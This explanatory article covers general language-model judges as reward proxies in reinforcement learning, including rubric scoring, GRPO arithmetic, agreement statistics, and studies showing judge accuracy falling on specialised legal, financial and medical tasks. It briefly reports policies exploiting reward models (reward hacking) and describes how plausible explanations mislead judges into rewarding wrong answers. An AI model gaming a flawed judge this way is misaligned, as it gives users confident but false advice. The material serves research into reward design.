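# General language-model judges as reward proxies, and their loss of precision on specialised tasks

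## How a language model's verdict becomes a reward

A large language model is a program that generates text, and for several years developers have also used these models as judges to grade text. A judge receives a question, another model's answer, and instructions on what a good answer looks like, and it outputs a verdict. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the practice broadly: a model takes some material together with a context, usually a prompt, and generates an evaluation, which may be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence.

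The instructions are in ordinary language, so the same judge can switch from grading poems to grading tax advice with a new prompt. A judge that isn't trained for any one subject is a general judge. The alternative is a dedicated evaluator, trained or built for a single domain or task, such as scoring translations.

Some developers use a judge's verdicts only to compare finished models, while others train on them. In training, the verdict becomes a numerical reward, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy (the model that wrote the answer) to increase that reward. The developers want good answers, but the algorithm receives only the number, so the judge's score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality they want. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the reward in training on human preferences "at best a proxy objective", and the same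 is true when a model does the judging.

A general judge can supply a numerical reward for nearly any task that can be expressed in words. However, it may grade a legal argument or a clinical answer less precisely than it grades an email, and the training algorithm cannot distinguish correct scores from mistaken ones.

The policy writes several answers to a question. The judge reads the question, an answer and the criteria, and outputs its verdicts. A formula turns the verdicts into one number per answer. The training algorithm then changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring answers less likely, and the process repeats with the next question.

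### Checkers, reward models and judges

A prompted judge is one possible source of the reward. Where the task allows it, developers prefer a rule-based checker, which is ordinary code that, for example, compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution or runs a program against a set of tests. The checker gives the same result every time, but someone has to be able to write the rule, and nobody has a rule for whether a doctor's explanation would reassure a frightened patient.

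A trained reward model is a neural network that scores an answer to a question. It comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert describes in three steps: developers teach a language model to follow instructions, train a reward model on people's preferences between answers, and then optimise the language model against the reward model's ratings. The standard of quality is encoded in the reward model's parameters, so changing that standard takes new data and more training. A prompted judge instead uses a standard written in the prompt, where anyone can read and edit it.

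The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI used all of these together in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It rewarded maths, coding and logic answers with rules. For helpfulness on general questions, it trained a reward model on 66,000 preference pairs labelled by a prompted judge. The judge, the company's own V3 model, compared each pair of answers four times in random order, and the developers kept only the pairs whose average scores differed by more than one point. The judge did not grade the policy during training, but its preferences influenced the policy through the reward model. DeepSeek-AI did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them (reward hacking), and it used the preference-based reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

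### Early history

The methods of the first papers on using AI verdicts as a training signal are still in use. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, replaced human labels for harmlessness with a model's choices. The model received a conversation, two possible replies labelled A and B, and one of 16 written principles drawn at random, such as an instruction to pick the less harmful reply. The probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" became the label. The team combined 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a preference model on them all, and used that model's score as the reward.

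In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested how well language models judge chatbots for evaluation. They had GPT-4, then a leading model, grade chatbots on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and found that it agreed with human preferences more than 80 percent of the time. For training, Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe a line of work that began with Constitutional AI and includes a 2024 method that used written rules directly as rewards for safety.

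A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for grading an answer. Rubric rewards in their present form date from 2025. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each medical or scientific question, then trained a policy on the grades a judge gave its answers using that rubric.

### Pairwise choices, single scores and rubrics

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers and picks the better one. Gu and colleagues list the usual variants: two options, a third option for a tie, or four options, which split ties into "both good" and "both bad". Developers can turn these choices into a reward by training a preference model on many of them, as Anthropic did. They can also feed the pairs to direct preference optimisation, which Shan and Shao describe as updating the policy from preferences with no scalar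 reward in between. Comparing every answer with every other quickly becomes computationally demanding, since four answers make six pairs and sixteen make 120.

In single-answer scoring, the judge rates one response at a time instead of comparing two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample prompt in which the judge writes its reasoning and then rates the response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The score is then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) describes such a set-up in which the judge also reads a reference answer, which is a trusted answer to the same question. A judge without one is called reference-free. Zheng and colleagues noted early on that single scores can miss small differences between two answers and are likely to shift more than pairwise results if the judge model changes.

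Rubric scoring breaks the judgment into pieces. In the common arrangement that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, describe, the judge receives the question, the answer and one criterion, writes a short critique, and outputs True or False. It repeats this for each criterion. The reward is then

reward = (sum of the weights of the satisfied criteria) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

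An answer that meets every positive criterion and triggers no penalty earns 1. Meeting a criterion with a negative weight, such as "recommends an unsafe dose", lowers the numerator but not the denominator, so a bad enough answer can score below zero. *CLR-voyance* (2026), on decision support for hospital inpatients, clips the result to the range from 0 to 1 and gives 0 to empty or repetitive answers. Gunjal and colleagues avoid negative weights by phrasing pitfalls positively ("avoids misinformation"), which lets them divide by the sum of all weights. With equal weights, as in *RubricArmor* (2026), the reward is the fraction of criteria the answer passes.

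Gunjal and colleagues note that a rule-based checker fits the same formula, because it is a rubric with one criterion and an exact test for it. *Autorubric* (2026), however, describes rubric rewards as interpretable but not deterministically verifiable. A developer can see which criterion earned the points, but a language model still judges whether the answer met it.

Adding up weights also loses information. An answer that meets only a criterion of weight 4 earns the same as one that meets two criteria of weight 2. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) replace the sum with a statistical model that treats the whole pattern of verdicts as evidence about quality. They report a modest gain of 1.7 points over ordinary training on a mix of medical, scientific and general rubrics. Most work still adds up the weights.

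In tests by Gunjal and colleagues, rubrics made a better reward than plain scores. They trained the same kind of policy several ways and tested it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics. The policy scored 23.9 percent when the judge rated answers from 1 to 10 without a reference answer, 31.7 percent when the judge rated them against a reference answer, and 35.9 percent in the best version, where the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. The test somewhat favours rubrics because it also grades by rubric, and the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, was the judge in both training and testing. Their multiple-choice science results don't have that problem, and they show a much smaller gain over plain scoring, at most 7 percent in relative terms.

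### From reward to training step

Much of this work trains with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the policy writes a group of answers. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer receives the answer's advantage. The update makes those tokens more likely in that context if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Older methods trained a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which takes less computation. DeepSeek-R1's version also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

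Suppose a user asks whether a creditor can still sue over an old debt. The rubric has four criteria, and the first, with weight 4, requires the answer to apply the right limitation period, including any rule that a part-payment restarts the clock. The other three, with weight 2 each, require the answer to use plain language, ask for the date of the last payment, and recommend local legal advice. Only the first needs specialist knowledge. The policy writes four answers. Answers 1 and 2 get the law right but miss one easy criterion each. Answer 3 gets the law wrong but is clear and helpful in every other respect. Answer 4 is poor.

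| Answer | Law right (weight 4) | Easy criteria met (weight 2 each) | Reward, correct judge | Advantage | Reward, one wrong verdict | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 2 of 3 | 0.8 | +0.82 | 0.8 | +0.33 |
| 2 | yes | 2 of 3 | 0.8 | +0.82 | 0.8 | +0.33 |
| 3 | no | 3 of 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 | +1.00 |
| 4 | no | 1 of 3 | 0.2 | −1.63 | 0.2 | −1.67 |

With correct verdicts, the group's mean score is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.245. Training reinforces the two legally sound answers, makes the poor one less likely, and leaves answer 3 about as likely as before. If the judge lacks the legal knowledge, it may wrongly mark the first criterion as met for answer 3 because that answer sounds confident. Answer 3 then scores 1.0, the mean rises to 0.7, and training reinforces this wrong answer the most. The two sound answers are reinforced less than half as strongly as they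 were with correct verdicts, although the judge graded both of them correctly.

(The figures divide by four inside the standard deviation. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention. Dividing by three shrinks all the advantages and keeps their order.)

A judge that cannot assess the legal criterion does even worse. If it marks all four answers True, the rewards are 0.8, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.6. If it marks them all False, the rewards are 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2. The advantages are 0, 0, +1.41 and −1.41 in both cases, so the criterion with the largest weight has no effect and the policy learns only from the three easy ones.

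Harshness or generosity that applies equally to every answer to a question does not change what the policy learns. If a judge takes 0.1 off each answer's score, the group mean falls by the same amount and the advantages stay the same. Only errors that differ between answers to the same question affect the policy, such as higher scores for answers with a confident tone.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify noise in the judge's scores. If noise leads the judge to score four equally good answers 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, the others get an advantage of −0.58 and the last gets +1.73, which is more than the sound legal answers got in the first example. If all four rewards are identical, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. For this reason, *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) says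 a reward should vary whenever the answers differ in quality.

A judge's verdicts can be too coarse as well as wrong, and the two problems don't always occur together. Zhang and colleagues compared True/False verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 on each criterion. Ratings produced fewer ties in all eight of their settings and led to better policies in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the stronger judge, but they were not consistently more accurate. Ten of 16 is close to chance, and the policies were very small by current standards, but the pattern with the stronger judge is hard to dismiss. They also found that asking for the verdict before the critique gave the best policy in 12 of 16 settings. They suggest that a weak judge that writes a mistaken critique first may then follow it.

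The advantage applies to the whole answer, including any parts that are wrong. In the debt example, the update that rewards answer 3 for its plain language also makes its false statement of law more likely. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, object to rewarding the whole answer uniformly for medical advice, where every part of a response has to be sound. They instead estimate how much each token contributed to the judge's verdict and divide the reward accordingly. This improves credit assignment but still assumes the verdict is right.

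Cost also affects how the judge is set up. At DeepSeek-R1's scale of 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, one judge call per answer would make 512 calls per step, and a separate call for each item of a ten-item rubric would make 5,120. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports that judge calls take up most of the running time. Its method uses a stronger model to write the rubrics once, in advance, and a cheaper model to do the repeated judging. Putting all criteria into one call also saves money, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests of judge formats it lowered the judge's accuracy in seven of eight settings. The judge that assigns rewards is therefore often much weaker than the best judge available.

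### Measuring how often a judge is right

Testing a judge requires a gold score, the best available estimate of an answer's true quality. This score may come from experts, an answer key or a stronger grader, and its source determines what the judge's measured accuracy means. In the comparison of judge formats, the gold labels were majority votes of three larger language models, so "accuracy" there means agreement with the majority of those models.

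The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases in which judge and gold label match. Zheng and colleagues define it for two groups of raters as the probability that a randomly chosen member of each agrees on a randomly chosen question. Some agreement comes free. Two raters who choose at random between two answers agree half the time, and with ties as a third option they agree a third of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

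kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two raters agree 70 percent of the time, kappa is 0.40 when chance agreement is 50 percent and 0.55 when it is 33 percent. The usual version, Cohen's kappa, calculates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label, which matters when one label is common. If experts accept 90 percent of answers, a judge that accepts everything agrees with them 90 percent of the time but has a kappa of 0.

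Neither number shows which way a judge errs, but two other rates do. The true-positive rate is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Some papers instead give the true-negative rate, which is one minus the false-positive rate. A judge that accepts everything scores 100 percent on both the true-positive and false-positive rates. The false-positive rate deserves special attention in training, since the mistake over answer 3 was a false positive on a single criterion.

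When a judge looks for failures, a "positive" means that it flagged an answer as a failure rather than accepted it, and the false-positive rate is the share of sound answers that it flags.

Precision on a task means how correctly and finely an evaluator separates better from worse answers on that task. No single statistic captures it. Flag precision is a narrower measure, the share of the answers a judge flags as failures that really are failures. Suppose a judge checks 1,000 answers, of which 50 are failures. It catches 45 of them and also flags 95 of the 950 sound answers. It has found 90 percent of the failures with a false-positive rate of 10 percent, but its flag precision is 45 out of 140, or 32 percent. A judge that flags only the ten most blatant failures has a flag precision of 100 percent but misses the other 40. If that judge supplied the reward, those 40 bad answers would go into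 training as good ones.

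## What one general judge gains across many tasks

A developer can move a general judge to a new task by writing new criteria, without collecting preference labels or retraining a reward model. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), a study of how clinicians' comments change a model's medical advice, used GPT-5.1 with separate prompts for several jobs: extracting the diagnoses and recommended next steps from an answer, finding where a given diagnosis came in the list, checking whether the answer echoed the clinician, and deciding whether the clinician's argument had changed the final diagnosis. When a clinician checked the output, at least 95 percent of each judge's findings were right, and each judge found at least 96 percent of what it should have. These are mostly reading tasks, though, which a judge can do without knowing whether the diagnoses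 are correct.

### Rewards for tasks that no rule can check

A general judge also lets developers use reinforcement learning on tasks where they can't write a rule-based checker. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, adds that rubrics help even where a checker exists, because they can penalise faulty reasoning that a check of the final answer would miss. The survey also describes work in which combining exact checks for closed questions with rubric rewards for open ones did better than using either alone.

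The *Rubrics as Rewards* experiments by Gunjal and colleagues are the clearest example of using the same general judge for different subjects. They used about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts, which ranged from organic chemistry to quantum mechanics. Larger models wrote a rubric for each prompt from a reference answer. A 7-billion-parameter policy then generated 16 answers per prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. GPT-4o-mini had no training as a judge, and only the rubrics changed between subjects.

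One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The rubric requires the answer to apply a particular formula and to recommend about 150 milliequivalents. GPT-4o-mini can therefore grade the dose by checking whether it appears in the answer, without having to work it out. A good rubric reduces much of the medical judgment to reading comprehension, which general models handle well.

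On HealthBench, policies trained with these rubrics scored up to 31 percent higher, in relative terms, than policies trained on the judge's plain 1-to-10 ratings. The advantage was small when the judge could see a reference answer while rating. Gunjal and colleagues also tried using the same generic criteria, such as whether the response is concise, for every question. This did worse than question-specific rubrics because the generic criteria missed what each question needed.

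The HealthBench scores given earlier help show where the medical knowledge came from. The highest, 35.9 percent, came from rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers, and physicians' rubrics scored about the same, at 34.8 percent. Rubrics that the same model wrote without reference answers scored 32.0 percent, barely above the 31.7 percent from showing the judge a reference answer and asking for a rating. The judge therefore needed no medical training, but the method still depended on a person or a stronger model having already answered the questions well.

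Because one model grades every task, upgrading it can help all of them at once. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on judge formats, replacing a 3-billion-parameter judge with a 20-billion-parameter one raised the trained policy's mean score in seven of eight comparisons across medicine and science, with the same rubrics and True/False verdicts. For the stronger of their two policies, the changes were tiny, ranging from a loss of 0.001 to a gain of 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1.

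### The cost of grading

Reinforcement learning needs more grades than experts can realistically supply. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford and colleagues tested judges on 200 summaries of patient records. The review *Artificial Authority* reports that their judge, o3-mini, took 22 seconds per summary, while physicians took around ten minutes. The judge's scores were close to the physicians', with an intraclass correlation of 0.818, where 1 means identical ratings.

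A physician who spends ten minutes on each answer would need about 85 hours to grade the 512 answers in a single training step at DeepSeek-R1's scale, while a language-model judge can grade them in parallel.

The difference in money is just as large. *Metric Match* (2026) cites earlier work that puts labelling by expert oncologists at up to $500 an hour, or about $83 for ten minutes. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recorded the cost of using 21 general judges to compare two conversations. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model that ranked sixth, cost $0.0023 per comparison. Comparing conversations isn't the same job as labelling cancer cases, but the price gap is too wide for that to matter much.

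A general judge saves work on grading, but someone still has to produce the criteria. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japanese healthcare, changing details such as emergency numbers, drug names and guidelines. GPT-5.5 drafted the changes, and specialists rewrote only 4.4 percent of the criteria from scratch. Even so, a specialist physician went through every consultation, two other physicians independently reviewed the result, and a group centred on physicians settled the points they flagged.

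It would be hard to repeat that much checking for the 20,000 medical prompts in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and Gunjal and colleagues had models write the rubrics to avoid the cost of human annotation. A finished rubric can at least be reused to grade any number of answers, which spreads the cost of writing it over a long training run.

### Accuracy from one task to the next

Cheap grades are useful only if enough of them are right. The early evidence came from ordinary chat, in the 2023 MT-Bench study. Zheng and colleagues asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare six chatbots' answers to questions on writing, role-play, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, science and the humanities. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85 percent of the time, while two humans agreed 81 percent of the time. Zheng and colleagues took this to mean that GPT-4 tended to side with the majority,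 which would let it agree with people more often than they agreed with each other.

Leaving out ties raises both figures. The study also counted a comparison as a tie if GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, so the 85 percent excludes those cases. Without ties, 859 of the 1,343 comparisons on the opening questions remained. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66 percent of the time and humans agreed with each other 63 percent. Chance agreement would be 33 percent.

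Agreement rose from about 70 percent when the two chatbots were close in quality to nearly 100 percent when they were far apart. The lower figure matters more for training, because GRPO compares answers that one policy wrote to the same question, and these are often close in quality. The questions were general, so the result doesn't show how well GPT-4 would have graded a legal opinion or a treatment plan.

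*JudgeBench* (2024) used harder pairs of responses and found lower accuracy. A judge built on GPT-4o chose correctly in only 56.57 percent of cases, with accuracy ranging from 50.65 to 75.00 percent by category. GPT-4o is an old model now, but the range shows how much a judge's accuracy can depend on the subject.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, ran a much larger test with small models. They had 16 open models of up to 14 billion parameters, with no extra training as judges, mark two other models' answers on eight benchmarks. Each configuration made 64,824 judgments. The judge was given the question, the answer key and the other model's answer, and marked that answer correct or incorrect. A program supplied the true label by comparing the final answer with the key. The best judge, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, matched the program's label on 89.55 percent of items.

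Most of the answers were correct, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored roughly 70 percent. The table compares two judges that gave one-word verdicts with that baseline, which is calculated from how often the two answering models were right.

| Benchmark | Subject | Accept everything (%) | Phi-4 (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | maths | 89 | 98 | 98 |
| GSM-Plus | maths | 70 | 97 | 97 |
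| MATH | maths | 63 | 92 | 93 |
| ARC-Easy | science | 85 | 88 | 61 |
| ARC-Challenge | science | 81 | 88 | 60 |
| HellaSwag | general | 61 | 80 | 55 |
| WinoGrande | general | 73 | 94 | 64 |
| TruthfulQA | general | 60 | 86 | 56 |

Phi-4 beats the baseline on every benchmark, though only by three points on ARC-Easy. Qwen2.5-7B marks maths as well as Phi-4 does, so testing it on maths alone would have suggested that it was an excellent judge. On the other five benchmarks, it does worse than accepting every answer would.

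Even the top judges scored only 76 to 80 percent on HellaSwag, where the task is to complete a passage sensibly, compared with 92 to 97 percent on maths. Laddha and colleagues attribute the drop to the common sense that HellaSwag demands, but this explanation is not fully convincing because the judges had the answer key. When they could reason at length, six judges from two model families, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, all scored between 79.2 and 79.8 percent. Such close agreement could also come from faults in the oracle's labels, in which case the best judges are more accurate on HellaSwag than they appear. Faulty labels wouldn't explain why Qwen2.5-7B scored far below other judges on the same items.

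The prompt explains part of Qwen2.5-7B's low accuracy. When the model was allowed to reason before giving a verdict, its accuracy rose from 61 to 86 percent on ARC-Easy and from 55 to 76 percent on HellaSwag. The same change lowered Phi-4's overall accuracy from 89.55 to 87.17 percent. Adapting a judge to a new task by changing its prompt is easy, but a prompt that works for one judge or task may not work for another.

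The best judge also depended on the form of the judgment. Phi-4 had the highest correlation with human ratings of news summaries (0.52) but came ninth at scoring MT-Bench conversations (0.21). Phi-4-Reasoning came first at scoring conversations (0.57) but fifth at marking answers right or wrong. The conversation test is weaker evidence because it had only 80 questions and larger models supplied the gold scores.

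The overall result is still strong evidence for generality, because a small model with no training as a judge could mark answers in maths, science and general reasoning when it had the answer key. Of the top three judges' mistakes, 60 to 65 percent were wrong answers accepted as right, the same kind of mistake that made training reinforce the false legal answer in the debt example. Laddha and colleagues left judging without a key for later work and caution that their findings may not carry over to medicine or law.

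### Stable rankings and accurate verdicts

*RankJudge* covers more specialised material with stronger judges. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations based on machine-learning papers, biomedical research and company financial reports, and planted a single flaw in one turn of one conversation in each pair. A judge earned credit only if it picked the better conversation, found the faulty turn and named the type of flaw. Tang and colleagues used the results to give both judges and pairs Elo ratings, as in chess. A judge rated 400 points above a pair should get it right ten times for every failure.

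The ranking was largely the same in all three domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first and GPT-5.5 second in each, and the same three models came last. The middle places varied more, with GPT-5.4 tenth in machine learning and fifth in finance, although the margins of error are wide. GPT-5.5 may have benefited from writing the test pairs. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the other 19 judges kept almost the same order.

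A model that judges well in one field will probably be among the better choices in another, which helps developers choose a judge. But it may not be accurate enough in either field. Suppose three judges correctly assess 95, 90 and 85 percent of machine-learning answers, and 65, 60 and 55 percent of finance answers. They rank the same in both fields, but even the best gets 35 percent of the finance answers wrong.

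The design of *RankJudge* makes accuracy especially hard to infer. Tang and colleagues removed 118 of 821 pairs because every judge gave the same result, and later removed the hardest 5 percent of the remainder, where labels were most often faulty. Both steps make sense for a ranking, but they discard any pair that all 21 judges get wrong, which could be evidence of a shared weakness. Most of the flaws also concerned conversational conduct, such as contradicting an earlier turn, evading a question or forgetting an instruction. The team left out plain factual error as a separate type, so a high score in biomedicine doesn't show that a judge can spot a false biomedical claim.

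Rewriting the prompt may not fix a judge that is not accurate enough. Tang and colleagues rewrote the prompt for Opus 4.7 in four ways, adding hints, decision rules and step-by-step reasoning, but no version made it as accurate as its predecessor, Opus 4.6.

Hisada and colleagues show that a ranking can stay stable even when many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. They graded 18 models with machine-translated HealthBench rubrics and again with versions that physicians had adapted to Japan. The two rankings were broadly the same (Kendall's tau of 0.817), but 17.7 percent of the verdicts on modified criteria changed, compared with 7.3 percent when the grader repeated the same grading. Under the translated rubrics, some answers had lost credit for advice that was right in Japan. The study ranked policies rather than judges, but the same reasoning applies, and in training each of those verdicts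 would have counted towards a reward.

Agreement between judges and experts also varies a great deal by task. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found agreement rates from 0.66 to 0.96 across 13 studies. GPT-4o's rate was 0.88 on the quality of medical images, but the same model scored lower on mental-health prompts.

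## Grading answers that the judge could not have produced

A judge that doesn't know a subject can't work out the right answer to compare with the one it is grading, but it must still output a verdict, so it relies mostly on how the answer reads. It favours fluency, a familiar format and plausible reasoning, but a wrong answer from a capable model often has all three. In the debt example, answer 3 gave the wrong limitation period in the tone a good lawyer would use for the right one.

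Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, measured how plausible explanations affect judges' decisions. They gave 14 judges images, including medical scans and charts, each with a question and a proposed answer but no reference answer, and varied only the accompanying explanation. On average, the judges rejected 42.4 percent of the wrong answers without an explanation and 29.7 percent with an ordinary justification. Deliberate persuasion techniques had about the same effect, so a sensible-sounding explanation was enough to mislead them. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, although explanations did mislead Luna on a separate dataset.

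The judges also rejected fewer right answers, 12.6 percent instead of 23.3 percent. They had become more lenient but not clearly worse at telling right from wrong. Equal leniency towards every answer would cancel out in GRPO. But a policy's answers to one question won't all have equally convincing explanations, and the more convincing ones would gain reward whether or not they were right.

### How specialists and GPT-4 explained their choices

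In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison between a general judge and specialists. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compared pairs of answers to 25 questions from their own field. GPT-4o had written one answer in each pair and GPT-3.5-turbo the other. GPT-4 then judged the same pairs.

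| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics (%) | Mental health (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and specialists | 64 | 60 |
| GPT-4 told to act as an expert, and specialists | 68 | 64 |
| Specialists with each other | 75 | 72 |
| GPT-4 and lay people | 80 | 80 |

Chance agreement is about half, so GPT-4's agreement with the specialists corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.2 to 0.36, and the specialists' agreement with each other corresponds to about 0.44 to 0.5. The expert persona may have had no real effect, since a difference of four percentage points equals one question in 25.

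The specialists explained their choices with knowledge that was not in the answers. One dietitian pointed out that a statement about carbohydrates and risk was misleading. Another said that a person with diabetes needed a warning about the ketogenic diet. A psychologist called one response harmful because it used a couple of nonspecific symptoms to tell the reader what condition they probably had.

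GPT-4 often missed problems like these, and its explanations tended to repeat details from the question or the answers. It also treated more detailed answers as clearer, while the specialists often preferred short answers that wouldn't overwhelm a client. GPT-4 and the specialists agreed more on whether an answer recommended professional help and had an encouraging tone, which anyone can see by reading the answer.

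GPT-4 agreed with lay people more than with specialists. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that this is because developers train models largely on lay people's preferences. GPT-4 and the lay readers may instead have lacked the same knowledge and relied on the same visible qualities. The researchers didn't test GPT-4 on the relevant facts, so their results can't separate these explanations.

### When the judge can't answer the question itself

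In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had models answer a set of questions and then grade other answers to the same questions.

Financial professionals wrote 80 two-part conversations, or 160 questions, with a full answer to each. Each question and answer took about an hour to write and verify. One question is how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's year-end accounts. The company pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 in each of the next two years. The correct treatment is to spread the $21,000 evenly over the two years, charge nine months of it ($7,875) to the current year, and accrue $4,875 on top of the $3,000 already paid. A wrong answer that charged only the $3,000 could look just as orderly.

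The team added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. GPT-4 had written the original reference answers, and the team corrected 15 of the 40 that had a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

Six models answered all 200 questions. Three people marked each answer, with the financial professionals marking the finance questions. An answer with any mistake counted as wrong. The team dropped the 14 percent of answers on which the markers reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges. They marked single answers as correct or incorrect, and chose between two answers when one was right and the other wrong. Each judge did this with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with a reference written by a human expert.

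The table gives each judge's kappa with the human markers on the pairs, split by whether the judge had itself answered the question correctly.

| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Answered correctly: expert reference | Got wrong: no reference | Got wrong: own answer as reference | Got wrong: expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
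| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge did much worse at grading answers to questions it had itself got wrong. Giving the judge its own answer as a reference didn't help, since that answer contained the mistake. An expert reference restored most of the lost agreement.

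The results for single answers are worse, and they are more relevant to rewards that score one response at a time. When the five judges graded answers to questions they had themselves got wrong, their kappas without a reference were between 0.03 and 0.18, close to chance. With an expert reference, the range was 0.56 to 0.81.

A reference helped so much that the judges could evidently compare answers with a correct one, but lacked the correct one themselves. Difficulty may also explain part of the result, since questions that a model gets wrong are likely to be harder in general, and perhaps harder for anyone to grade. The split is a little noisy, because each model answered each question only once and may have failed some by bad luck.

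This is awkward for training because the questions a policy most needs to learn from are the ones it gets wrong, and a judge of similar ability will often get them wrong too. A better judge helps, but in this experiment a good reference often helped more. Qwen2.5-7B with an expert reference graded single answers more accurately than the much stronger GPT-4o without one.

### What makes a reference useful

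A model's answer can serve as the reference if people have verified it. Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference across all five judges, using the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Expert references gave a kappa of 0.69 and GPT-4o's human-verified answers gave 0.61, with overlapping margins of error. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question. It fell to 0.21 with a subtly wrong reference, mainly because the judges then rejected correct answers.

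Developers can therefore have a model draft the references, but someone has to check them, because even MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, contained 15 faulty answers.

A judge also has to follow a correct reference when its own answer would be different. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing the reference answers to factual questions with false ones and telling judges to grade against the reference regardless. Half of the answers being graded matched the reference and half didn't, so guessing would score 50 percent. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent when the replacement was a random answer of the same type, and it often rejected answers that matched the reference exactly. With more plausible replacements, its accuracy fell only to 77.1 percent.

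Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capability doesn't solve the problem, and some of their larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones. But GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points in their tests, which suggests otherwise. Reasoning seems to matter more than size here, since a version of Qwen-3-30B that reasons at length before answering lost 13.8 points on the science questions, while the ordinary version lost 49.3.

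False references are artificial, but real ones can also contradict what a judge learned in training. This can happen when a law or clinical guideline has changed since then, or when the right advice differs between countries, as it did for the Japanese consultations.

For short factual answers, a judge that knows what to look for makes few mistakes. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), the judge decided whether a response contained the correct answer or a synonym for it, and matched a human annotator in 98 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the type of question. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) used GPT-5.6-Sol to grade answers about little-known facts and found 90 to 93 percent agreement with human annotators. According to the annotators, GPT-5.6-Sol itself gave complete answers to only 37 percent of these questions. It could grade answers to many questions that it could not fully answer,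 presumably because the grading criteria supplied the facts.

Other material can matter as much as a reference answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied what judges were shown on seven public benchmarks, such as the constraints an answer had to respect. The material provided made more difference than the choice among three judges, the most expensive of which cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. When a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that lacked this material, the revised answers were worse than the originals on instruction following and question answering.

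When no reference answer exists, a judge can look for evidence or decline to grade. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes accepting a verdict on a factual answer only when the judge's confidence is high enough.

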